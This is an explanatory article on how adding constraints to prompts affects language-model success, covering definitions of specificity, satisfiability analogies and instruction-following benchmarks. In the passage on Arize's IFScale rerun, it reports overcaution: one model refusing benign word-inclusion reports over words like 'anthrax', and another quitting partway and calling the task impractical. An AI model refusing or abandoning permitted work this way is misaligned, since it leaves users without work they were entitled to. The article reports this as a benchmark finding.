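# Prompt specificity and difficulty: how added constraints affect the performance of language models

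## What makes one prompt more specific than another

Prompt specificity is the degree to which a prompt's requirements narrow the range of acceptable responses. A prompt is the text given to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. "Write a story about a robot in under 200 words, without commas" is more specific than "write a story" because far fewer stories satisfy it. Language models usually do worse when a prompt has more requirements. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on representing prompts as geometric regions, suggests one reason is that each added requirement shrinks the set of acceptable responses, so the model has a smaller region in which to find an answer. Testing that explanation requires a definition of "more specific", and the literature contains several conflicting ones.

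### Constraints, stated and unstated

A constraint is a requirement that every valid response to a prompt must meet. The base task is what the prompt asks for before anyone adds constraints, such as "write a story". The line between the two is partly a matter of convention. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) break the prompt "Create a short and funny joke about research" into four constraints, on length, style, subject and document type, so even being a joke counts as a constraint. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) keep the task description fixed and add up to ten requirements, so that only the number of requirements varies. They also note that some authors say "instruction" where others say "constraint".

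Real prompts often contain several constraints. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports an average of 2.28 per prompt in a collection of prompts from software code. Nearly 14% of the prompts had five or more, and some had as many as 155.

An explicit constraint is written in the prompt, while an implicit one isn't but must still be met for a response to be correct. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a question that spread on social media in February 2026, about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash rules out walking. Li and colleagues isolate this constraint by changing the purpose of the trip to buying a gift card, which makes walking the right answer.

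Readers infer unstated constraints using background knowledge, logical judgement or arithmetic, according to *ImpRIF* (2026). Sometimes a description of the situation implies them. For example, in *FollowBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) take a question about working productively from home and add that the person asking has a small child. Advice that ignores the child would then be poor, even though the prompt doesn't explicitly rule it out.

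Implicit constraints are harder to determine than explicit ones. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a paper on requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who wants "Do Not Disturb" switched on during a medical appointment but may still want emergency contacts to get through. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the set of valid responses includes one without that exception.

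### The set of valid responses

For a prompt x, let S(x) be the set of valid responses, meaning all responses that meet every constraint of x. Bhuiya and colleagues pair it with a set C(x), which holds every constraint that is true of all valid responses to x. They prove that the two sets grow in opposite directions:

C(a) ⊇ C(b) if and only if S(a) ⊆ S(b)

Prompt a has all the constraints of prompt b exactly when every valid response to a is also valid for b. To prove this, first suppose that a has all of b's constraints. A valid response to a meets all of a's constraints, including all of b's, so it is valid for b. For the converse, suppose that every valid response to a is also valid for b, and take any constraint of b. It holds for every valid response to b, and therefore for every valid response to a, so it is also a constraint of a.

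When S(a) lies inside S(b), prompt a entails prompt b. The term comes from logic, where a statement entails whatever must be true if the statement is true. Prompt a is more specific than b when a has every constraint of b and at least one that b lacks. For example, Bhuiya and colleagues describe a request for a short story about a robot's adventure, which entails a request for a short adventure story and adds the constraint "Make the story about a robot."

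Valid responses can be counted exactly in a small case, though nobody can list all valid adventure stories. There are 27 strings of three letters over the alphabet a, b and c (3 × 3 × 3). The constraint "starts with a" leaves 9. Adding "no repeated letter" leaves 2, abc and acb, and adding "ends with c" leaves only abc. Adding "contains b" then removes nothing, because abc already contains b. A constraint is redundant when it removes no response that the other constraints allow.

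Whether a constraint is redundant depends on the rest of the prompt. On its own, "contains b" removes 8 of the 27 strings. In the prompt with all four constraints, both "contains b" and "no repeated letter" are redundant, because abc is the only string that starts with a, ends with c and meets either one. Removing one of the two has no effect, but removing both leaves three valid strings: aac, abc and acc.

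Constraints can also conflict. For example, no string can both start with a and consist only of c's. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts contradictory constraints in their own category and reports that they are common in online logs. A contradictory prompt has no valid answers, so S(x) is empty. Because the empty set is a subset of every other set, the formal definition makes such a prompt more specific than any prompt that has a valid answer. Harada and colleagues avoid this case by combining only compatible requirements.

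A constraint that a model happens to meet unasked differs from a redundant one because it still rules out some responses. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Answer in proper English," which rules out responses in broken English or another language, though most models would not have produced them anyway. To screen out such constraints, Canaverde and colleagues sample responses to 100 tasks without the constraint and keep it only if each of their judges finds that at least 70% of the responses break it. Unlike redundancy, which follows from the constraints alone, the result of this test can depend on the model.

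### Inclusion and counting can disagree

Inclusion leaves many pairs of prompts unordered. "Starts with a" and "ends with c" each leave 9 strings, but neither set contains the other, since aaa is valid only for "starts with a" and bbc only for "ends with c". Prompts for a story about a robot and a story about a shipwreck are also unordered. Bhuiya and colleagues call such prompts siblings, meaning that they share a more general parent, here "write a story", but do not entail each other.

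Counting constraints makes it possible to compare any two prompts. Bhuiya and colleagues define specificity both by count and by inclusion. In their main text, it is the number of explicit and implicit constraints in a prompt, excluding redundant ones. The definition by inclusion is in their appendix. They treat the two as one idea, and the two do agree when each prompt in a series adds a non-redundant constraint to the previous one.

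In other cases, inclusion and count can give opposite answers. The single constraint "the string is abc" leaves one string, while the pair "starts with a" and "ends with c" leaves three, including abc. The first prompt is therefore more specific by inclusion, but the second is more specific by count. Wording alone can also change the count. "The string is abc" is one constraint and "starts with a, has no repeated letter and ends with c" is three, but both allow only abc.

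One fix would be to count every constraint in C(x), including those implied by the stated ones. If the set of possible constraints is finite, as Bhuiya and colleagues assume, a more specific prompt would then always get a higher number. But they acknowledge that nobody can write out C(x) for a real prompt, and this count would also include the redundant constraints that their definition leaves out.

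The gap also appears in a human study by Bhuiya and colleagues. Participants judged separately how many conditions each of two prompts imposed and whether one prompt contained the other. In an example they were given, a request for four descriptions of a painting with a mountain, a blue sky and a tree is more specific than a request to name the three primary colours of light, although neither request entails the other. Judged by the number of valid answers, this ranking looks backwards, because the question about light has one correct answer, apart from differences in wording, while the painting allows endless descriptions. Annotators also often disagreed on the counting question. Any two of them agreed on 45.3% of pairs on average, against 33% by chance, and the researchers note that people can reasonably differ over whether "article" is more specific than "essay".

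Inclusion is the safer definition for an argument about a shrinking set of valid responses, because it guarantees that the valid responses to the more specific prompt are a proper subset of those to the other. A higher number of constraints guarantees this only when one prompt extends the other.

### Length, explanation and vocabulary

Longer prompts are not always more specific. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, make this point about image descriptions, which they treat as more specific when they fit fewer possible images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair", but a wordy paraphrase of "red chair" is not. They had a language model lengthen descriptions either by padding them or by adding details from other people's descriptions of the same image, then measured how well each version picked out its image from a set of 5,000. On average, the right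 image ranked about 12th with added details, 27th with the short original and 34th with padding. Padding a prompt likewise leaves S(x) unchanged, as when a request for a story is reworded to be more polite.

Detail can also clarify a task without changing which responses are valid. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 participants solve one of two programming tasks with ChatGPT. Some participants first had to write out constraints, forbidden behaviour and edge cases, and their programs failed 47.2% fewer hidden tests than those of participants who wrote no specification. A lighter template cut failures by only 8.7%. Each task had the same hidden tests in every group, so the same programs could pass. The written specifications helped the model by making implicit constraints explicit.

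Some authors use "specificity" for this kind of detail. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) and *DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) both report that more specific prompts improve results. Their experiments involve underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that graders will apply anyway. Bhuiya and colleagues expressly set such prompts aside, so the apparent conflict with the decline they want to explain comes mostly from different uses of the word "specificity".

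In *Prompt Engineering*, Schreiter (2025) uses "specificity" to mean specialised vocabulary, such as "sepsis" instead of "infection" or "titanium" instead of "metal". Schreiter scores nouns and verbs by their position in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to particular, and swaps more or less specialised words into questions on science, medicine and law. Across four models, more specialised wording generally made no significant difference to performance. Swapping words changes how the question is phrased but doesn't necessarily add a requirement for the answer.

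### Difficulty and the two success rates

Difficulty is how likely a given model is to fail on a prompt, so unlike S(x), it depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues sort their prompts into five difficulty levels by the number of added constraints, a practice that Zhang and colleagues criticise as an oversimplification. Human intuition does not reliably predict difficulty either. Lu and colleagues asked annotators how hard it would be to write a valid response to each of their style prompts, and compared the answers with the quality of responses from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The correlation was −0.15, which they read as no relationship. For example, GPT-3 did badly on stories with a comedy plot, which annotators thought easy to write, and well on dystopian stories, which they thought hard.

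Researchers therefore estimate difficulty from a model's actual responses. Suppose that a test has m prompts and that prompt i has nᵢ constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. Two averages are in common use:

per-constraint success rate = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

joint success rate = (1/m) Σᵢ [ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

Partial success raises the per-constraint rate but not the joint rate, because the product Πⱼ sᵢⱼ in the joint rate is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers two prompts with four constraints each, and meets all four in one response and three in the other. Its per-constraint rate is 87.5% and its joint rate is 50%.

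Both rates have many names. Two of the pairs below come from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, and *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which covers training models to follow several constraints at once.

| Source | Per-constraint rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
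| Jiang and colleagues | soft satisfaction rate | hard satisfaction rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | constraint satisfaction rate | instruction satisfaction rate |
| Harada and colleagues | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| *MDP-GRPO* | soft success rate, constraint accuracy | hard success rate, prompt accuracy |

Zhou and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a single constraint, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues also pool the constraints from all prompts before calculating the share that a model meets, which gives more weight to prompts with many constraints. If a model meets the only constraint in one prompt and one of the four constraints in another, the average over prompts is 62.5%, but the pooled share is 40%. The two calculations give the same result when all prompts have the same number of constraints.

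The values of sᵢⱼ come from programmatic checks or LLM judges. A programmatic check is a program that tests a constraint, for example by counting words or searching for a forbidden one. An LLM judge is a language model used to assess whether a response meets a constraint, including constraints that a simple program cannot test, such as a humorous tone. The choice of test can change the result considerably. On prompts with five constraints, Harada and colleagues obtained a joint success rate of 57.4% with programmatic checks and 81.5% with GPT-4o as the judge.

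## Why fewer valid responses might mean a harder task

Bhuiya and colleagues' shrinking-set argument rests on the intuition that a model is less likely to give a valid response when fewer responses are valid. That is true if the probability of each response stays the same, but a constraint changes the prompt and can therefore change what the model writes.

### If the model ignored the constraint

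A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and draws its response from that distribution. Let q(y|x) be the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Its chance of success is the total probability of the valid responses:

P(x) = Σ q(y|x), summed over all y in S(x)

The joint success rate estimates the average of P(x) over the prompts in a test.

Now let x′ be x with one more constraint, so that S(x′) lies inside S(x). If the model's distribution stayed the same, P(x′) would be the sum of the same probabilities over fewer responses. Because no probability is negative, P(x′) could not be higher than P(x), and it would be lower if the model ever gave a response that was valid for x but broke the new constraint. This proof holds for any model and any constraint.

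Having fewer valid responses does make a task harder for some search procedures. One is generate-and-test, which proposes complete candidates without regard to the constraints and then checks each one. Mammen and Hogg (1997), in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, note that the work it requires rises steadily as the number of solutions falls. For example, a program that types three random letters from a, b and c needs three attempts on average to produce a string that starts with a, and 27 to produce abc.

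### The cost of a constraint in bits

Information theory offers a unit for this loss. The cost of a constraint is

cost = −log₂(share of otherwise valid responses that meet the constraint)

A constraint that half of the responses meet costs one bit, and one that a quarter of them meet costs two. A redundant constraint costs nothing. For the three-letter strings, the costs are:

| Constraint added | Valid strings before | Valid strings after | Cost in bits |
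|---|---|---|---|
| starts with a | 27 | 9 | 1.58 |
| no repeated letter | 9 | 2 | 2.17 |
| ends with c | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| contains b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 4.75 bits (log₂ 27), the information needed to pick out one string from 27. The order of the constraints doesn't change the total, but it does change the number of bits each one adds. If it comes first, "ends with c" adds 1.58 bits, while "contains b" adds 0.51.

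Researchers who study search problems use a similar measure. *Randomness and Structure*, a chapter on what makes such problems hard, defines the "constrainedness" of a class of problems as

κ = 1 − log₂(expected number of solutions) / N

where N is the number of bits needed to write down a candidate solution. When the number of solutions is known exactly, κ is the total cost of the constraints as a fraction of N. For the strings it rises from 0 to 0.33, 0.79 and finally 1.

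These figures assume that every string is equally likely. Language models are much more likely to produce some strings than others, so measuring a constraint's difficulty for a particular model requires weighting each response by its probability, q(y|x). For example, "Answer in proper English" adds close to zero bits of difficulty for a model that would have done so anyway.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, measured how unevenly models choose among valid answers. They gave six models puzzles that match five entities to five different values, with a list of facts that leaves two, four or six valid assignments. On puzzles with six solutions, each model's most common solution made up roughly 54 to 73% of its valid answers. A new fact that ruled out every other solution would lower the log-probability of a valid answer by 2.58 bits for a writer that chose uniformly among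 the six, but by less than one bit for these models.

### The missing premise

The added constraint is part of the new prompt, so q(y|x′) generally differs from q(y|x). Let F be the success the model would have on x′ if its distribution did not change, that is, the sum of q(y|x) over S(x′). Then

log₂ P(x′) = log₂ P(x) − cost + shift

where the cost, for this model, is log₂(P(x)/F) and the shift is log₂(P(x′)/F). The shift measures how much probability the model moves onto the smaller set once the constraint is in the prompt. Success falls only when the shift is smaller than the cost.

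Suppose a model asked for a story gives a valid one 90% of the time, and 1% of its responses are valid stories without commas. If the prompt adds "without commas" but the model's responses don't change, success falls by a factor of 90, or about 6.5 bits (log₂ 90). If the model instead adapts and gives a valid story without commas 72% of the time, such stories have become 72 times as likely, a shift of about 6.2 bits (log₂ 72), and success drops from 90% to 72%. If it did so 90% of the time, success would not drop, even though the set of valid responses had shrunk just as much.

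The argument therefore holds only if models shift too little probability onto the smaller set. This is a claim about how models behave, and it doesn't follow from the definition of S(x). Even if models do shift too little, the size of the set may not be the cause, since interference between constraints or a lack of similar training examples could have the same effect. Separating these explanations takes further experiments.

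In some tasks the shift is almost complete. Hou and Tang ranked each puzzle's solutions by the order in which a simple search, taking the entities by name, would reach them. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the last-ranked solution in only 4 to 10% of requests, averaged over puzzles. Hou and Tang then added facts that left only one solution. When that was the last-ranked one, the models gave it in 95 to 100% of requests, compared with the 4 to 10% expected if their distributions had not changed. Two other models each answered all 2,304 such requests correctly.

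Those added facts also make the puzzle easier, as Hou and Tang acknowledge. "E1 is in V3" rules out other solutions, but it also reveals one of the five values, leaving the model to work out four. Half of the solutions in the six-solution puzzles required more than one such fact.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They told the models in which order to consider the entities and values, and to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. These instructions also single out one solution, but don't reveal any of its values. The share of responses giving that solution rose by 39 to 91 percentage points, depending on the model. So models can shift a lot of probability to one solution without being told any part of it. All these puzzles have at most six solutions, and Hou and Tang did not test open-ended writing.

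### Tasks with one valid response

Repeating a sentence exactly is easy for a language model even though only one response is valid, and it is easier than writing a good short story, which has countless valid responses. Tasks with the same number of valid responses can also differ in difficulty. Adding a column of fifty 30-digit numbers is harder than adding 2 and 3, although each sum has one correct answer.

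In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) asked 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, whether logical formulas were satisfiable, meaning that some way of setting the variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. Each formula has only one correct answer, yes or no, but performance fell sharply as the number of variables grew and was especially weak above 25. Many models tended to call every formula satisfiable, so the researchers also used pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model classified both correctly.

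A defender of the argument can reply that it compares a prompt x with a stricter version of the same prompt, x′, rather than with an unrelated task. Every valid response to x′ is also valid for x, so if a model's responses to x′ were graded by the criteria for x, their success rate could only stay the same or rise. A model that could think of the helpful constraint for itself would therefore never need to do worse on x than on x′.

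A response that satisfies a stricter prompt also satisfies the looser version, but models given the looser version don't always find that response. For example, "name a prime number above one million" requires the model to recall or find a prime. Adding "and make it 1,000,003" leaves only one valid response, but the model can copy it from the prompt. A constraint can supply information as well as rule responses out, so the stricter prompt may be easier if that information is hard to find.

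In Sudoku, each printed digit is a constraint on the finished grid, so erasing one can never reduce the number of valid grids. Yet *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists fewer printed digits as a source of difficulty. In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (2020), neural networks trained on Sudoku also did worse on puzzles with more solutions, which had fewer digits filled in. That study compared different puzzles, though, and its networks were not general language models.

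The reply works best for constraints that restrict the response without helping the model write it. "Without commas" doesn't help a model write a good story, while "the hero's secret is that she sank the ship" rules out most stories but supplies a plot.

### Problems that get harder, then easier

Computer scientists have studied the relation between constraints and difficulty for decades, using random satisfiability problems. In the version called 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each naming three variables. A clause might require that A is true, or B is false, or C is true. Only one of the eight settings of A, B and C breaks it, so each clause leaves 7/8 of all assignments, which narrows the set by 0.19 bits. With n variables and m random clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, gives the general formula. Adding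 clauses reduces the number of solutions on average, so if difficulty depended only on that number, it should keep rising as clauses are added.

For typical search algorithms it rises and then falls. In 1991, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, examined several kinds of problem, including colouring the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes match. The hard cases clustered at the boundary between underconstrained problems, which have many solutions, and overconstrained ones, which rarely have any. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how to generate random formulas that are hard to test. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, summarise the results for a standard solver:

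- With fewer than about three clauses per variable, it settled most formulas very quickly.
- Between about three and six, the average difficulty was dramatically greater, with a peak near the ratio at which half of the formulas are satisfiable.
- Above about six, formulas were harder than at low ratios, but only moderately.

Large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Until recently, the existence of such a sharp threshold for clauses of every length was a conjecture. Carenini settled the question first, and an internal OpenAI model found a proof shortly afterward, which Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The theorem is about whether solutions exist, not how much work it takes to find them.

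The usual explanation for the peak is that a new constraint removes solutions, which makes the search harder, but also exposes wrong choices earlier, which makes it easier. Near the boundary there are few solutions and many near-solutions. Cheeseman and colleagues found that their colouring algorithm often extended a near-solution until it was almost complete, then had to undo its work, sometimes all the way back to the start. Deep in the overconstrained region, any solution is easy to find because the alternatives fail early. This describes typical cases only, since Gent and Walsh (1994) found some extraordinarily hard problems in the region that is usually easy.

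Mammen and Hogg tested the explanation by holding the number of solutions fixed. They generated problems with ten variables, three possible values for each and exactly one solution, and varied the number of forbidden pairs of values. If the explanation were complete, extra constraints could only make these problems easier, so the search effort should have fallen steadily. With a fairly sophisticated search method, the effort still rose and then fell as forbidden pairs were added.

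The result depends on the algorithm. For problems with no solution, the peak appeared with the sophisticated method but not with a simpler one. Mammen and Hogg suggest that difficulty depends partly on the size of the smallest group of variables that already makes a problem unsolvable. Among unsolvable problems with the same number of constraints, searches took longer on average when this group was larger. So even for ordinary search algorithms, the number of solutions only partly determines how hard a problem is.

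### What this says about language models

Tests of language models on 3-SAT give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) turned formulas with up to ten variables into puzzles about ordering food to satisfy a group. When the models had to find an order that satisfied everyone, only GPT-4 showed the easy-hard-easy pattern. The other models did well with few constraints and badly with more.

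Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in a follow-up, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* In the hard region, accuracy fell to about 10% for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On satisfiable formulas, these models did better when a larger share of possible assignments was valid, as the shrinking-set argument predicts. But DeepSeek R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before answering, was about equally accurate whatever the share. Its written reasoning often resembled a search that goes back and tries another branch. A small set of valid responses may therefore reduce accuracy less when a model can search before it answers.

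Zhang, Chen and Chen found no easy-hard-easy pattern at 75 variables, but their comparison relied partly on how many decision points the models reported using. The researchers consider these reports a poor guide to any search the models carried out.

Random satisfiability is also an imperfect model of writing to a prompt. Difficulty means the number of steps for a solver, but the chance of failure for a language model. Random clauses eventually contradict one another as more are added, whereas most prompt tests use constraints chosen to be compatible. Tight constraints help a solver abandon a bad partial answer early, but a model that writes a story straight through, without planning or revising, gets little of that benefit.

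Writing constraints also differ from clauses in random 3-SAT in that they are not interchangeable. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a paper on how models handle increasing numbers of instructions, makes this point about tests that ask for a coherent text containing a list of words. Each word has to fit with all the others, so a longer list changes the difficulty of the task as well as the number of requirements.

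The satisfiability results show that a problem with fewer solutions is not necessarily harder, but they give no reason to expect that a tenth constraint will make a story easier to write. A story prompt with ten constraints usually still has a vast number of valid responses, so it is probably most similar to an underconstrained satisfiability problem, where adding constraints tends to make the search harder.

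### Any valid response or the best one

So far, success has meant giving any valid response. The argument also has a version about quality. Suppose u(y) scores every response by a standard that doesn't change with the prompt, such as how gripping a story is. Then

the highest u(y) in S(x′) ≤ the highest u(y) in S(x)

as long as both sets contain a best response. The best story without commas cannot be more gripping than the best story of any kind, because it is one of the candidates for that title. Unlike the claim about success, this needs no premise about the model's probabilities.

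This result is weaker than it looks, however, because the maximum falls only if the constraint removes every one of the best responses, and some of the best stories may contain no commas. The inequality also doesn't measure how close a model comes to the best possible response. A model that usually writes rambling stories might write better ones under a strict word limit, even though the limit rules out some masterpieces.

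The standard for scoring responses also has to stay fixed. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) defines the task as finding the most probable response among those that meet every constraint. Adding a constraint shrinks that set, but the probabilities depend on the prompt, so they change too and the highest one can rise.

Bhuiya and colleagues use a version of the quality argument to interpret test results. They reason that if a model performs well on a prompt, the set of valid responses contains a high-quality response that the model can produce. In their example, a model does well on romantic stories but badly on adventure stories about robots, especially when the stories are also romantic. They conclude that its weakness is robot adventures and that it is probably good at other kinds of romantic story.

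Good performance shows that a model can produce good responses, but bad performance is harder to interpret because a model may be able to produce a good response and still rarely give it. Hou and Tang's models, for example, rarely gave some solutions until the prompt singled them out.

The two versions also need different measurements. The joint success rate measures whether responses are valid, so a dull story that meets every constraint counts as a full success. Testing the quality version requires scoring the story itself by the same standard with and without the added constraints. An overall rating of how well a response answers its prompt mixes validity and quality, so a low rating could mean either a broken constraint or a poor story that meets every constraint.

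## How success falls as constraints are added

IFEval (2023) was an early and widely used test of whether models meet constraints. Zhou and colleagues wrote 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *COMPLEXIF* that leading models now score close to 100% on IFEval. The test doesn't isolate the effect of adding constraints, because prompts with more constraints also have different base tasks.

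In FollowBench, Jiang and colleagues added up to five constraints, one at a time, to the same starting prompt and used an LLM judge to grade the responses. Nearly all of the 13 models they tested did worse with five constraints than with one, according to a summary in *Instruction Capacity*. But the results are noisy. Harada and colleagues point out that the part of FollowBench that mixes types of constraint has only 17 prompts for each number of constraints, and that scores sometimes rise when a constraint is added.

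### Up to ten constraints on the same task

Harada and colleagues' larger test, ManyIFEval, has 216 base tasks, such as writing a blog post about how to sleep well. Each task comes in ten versions, with one to ten constraints. The constraints belong to 15 of the 25 IFEval types. The researchers left out types that often clash with others, such as a demand for two different responses, and types that models rarely satisfied even when given alone. Programs check whether a response meets each constraint.

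One prompt asks for the sleep post with exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter m, at least two placeholders in square brackets, and at least 400 words, without the words "reason" or "review". GPT-4o wrote at least four bullet points, so its response failed the joint test whether or not it met the other four constraints.

The table shows joint success rates for models released in 2024 and early 2025. The last column gives the per-constraint rate on prompts with ten constraints.

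| Model | 1 constraint | 3 | 5 | 10 | Per-constraint rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 97% | 92% | 81% | 53% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 88% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 86% | 71% | 39% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 81% | 71% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 73% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
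| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 85% | 63% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 71% | 40% | 2% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 36% | 8% | 0% | 55% |

With one constraint, all of these models except the small Gemma 2 score between 94% and 100%. With ten, the same eight range from 2% to 78%, so a test with few constraints can hide large differences. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B also score within about two points of each other on IFEval, at 84 to 86%. The per-constraint rate falls much less than the joint rate. GPT-4o still meets 85% of individual constraints when given ten, but meets all ten in only about one response in five.

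Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better. DeepSeek-R1 met all ten constraints twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini's rate rose from 53% to 64% to 78% as Harada and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high. Before writing the sleep post, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through the constraints one by one and collected words containing the letter m.

The decline is regular enough to predict from the number of constraints alone. Harada and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates a probability. For combinations of constraints not used to fit the model, its predictions were off by about four percentage points at five constraints and two at ten. Predictions were less accurate for prompts with more constraints than those used in fitting. A regression fitted on prompts with up to five constraints missed the result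 at ten by 15 points on average, while one fitted on up to nine missed it by three. The number of constraints probably predicts success this well because every prompt draws on the same 15 types of constraint.

StyleMBPP, the other test by Harada and colleagues, has 500 short Python programming problems with one to six rules about coding style. There are only six rules in total, so a prompt with all six includes every rule in the shorter versions. GPT-4o followed all the given style rules 93% of the time with one rule and 68% with six. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 97% to 13% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 96% to 1%, although both had beaten GPT-4o on ManyIFEval. How quickly a model's success declines therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

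Much of the difference came from a single rule, a limit of 79 characters per line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 97% of programs when it was the only rule, but in 2% when the prompt contained all six rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. The share of programs that worked correctly stayed fairly stable as the number of style rules grew.

### From ten required words to thousands

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much higher numbers of constraints in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. In their test, IFScale, they asked 20 models from seven providers to write a business report that contained between 10 and 500 specified words. A program counted only exact matches, so "customers" did not count as "customer". With 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them. This is a per-constraint rate, and a report at that level lacks 160 of the required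 words.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues found three shapes of decline:

- **Threshold:** o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models from 2025, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, after which their scores fell and varied more between runs.
- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, lost accuracy at a steady rate.
- **Exponential:** GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost much of their accuracy early, and the decline then slowed.

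A word's position in the list also mattered. When the list was short, models missed words in the first and last thirds about equally often. With 150 to 200 words, they missed noticeably more from the last third, and on the longest lists the errors were again spread evenly. The direction of the effect can depend on the model. *Instruction Capacity* describes a 2024 experiment by Bingxuan Li and colleagues with lists of 3 to 20 words, in which GPT-4 more often included the early words and Llama 3 8B the late ones.

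These scores went out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first retested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were within three percentage points of the originals with few required words and within about ten with 500. Newer models then included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

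DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out required words when given about 750 of them, and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at counts up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

Some failures came from models refusing or stopping early rather than losing track of words. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused because a long random list was likely to contain a suspicious combination, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize had to remove such words and retry many requests. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through and wrote that a coherent report with thousands of required words was not practical.

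Arize concludes that leading models became almost ten times better at following instructions in a year. Its results support this conclusion only for instructions to include specific words, which Arize treats as a proxy for instructions in general. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50, so it would fail a test that requires every word.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and used a program to check their responses. The rules came in several formats, such as plain prose or a table, and appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. According to *Instruction Capacity*, almost no response from any of the five models followed every rule once there were 80, whatever the format or position. Position mattered at least as much as format, but the better choice differed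 between models.

Eliav's result looks incompatible with Arize's, and the choice between average and joint success rates doesn't explain the gap. An average of 100% at 500 words means that every report contained every word, so the joint success rate was also 100%. The gap must come from the rules, the models or other details of the tests.

### Low scores with one to three constraints

Xu and colleagues found that models scored low with far fewer constraints. In the main part of their test, ComplexIF, a model sees a conversation with four to ten user messages. One to three of these messages introduce a constraint, and the model's final response must meet every constraint. The constraints come from IFBench, a 2025 successor to IFEval with new types of constraint that programs can check.

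One of these constraints requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 broke it in a poem by ending one sentence with "sea" and starting the next with "Sea-light".

Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,245 such tasks. The table shows the average joint success rate and the results for some of the models, including two from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

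| Model | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 14.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

With three constraints, most models scored about a third of what they scored with one, whether their single-constraint score was high or low. The two Gemini models scored about half of what they scored with one.

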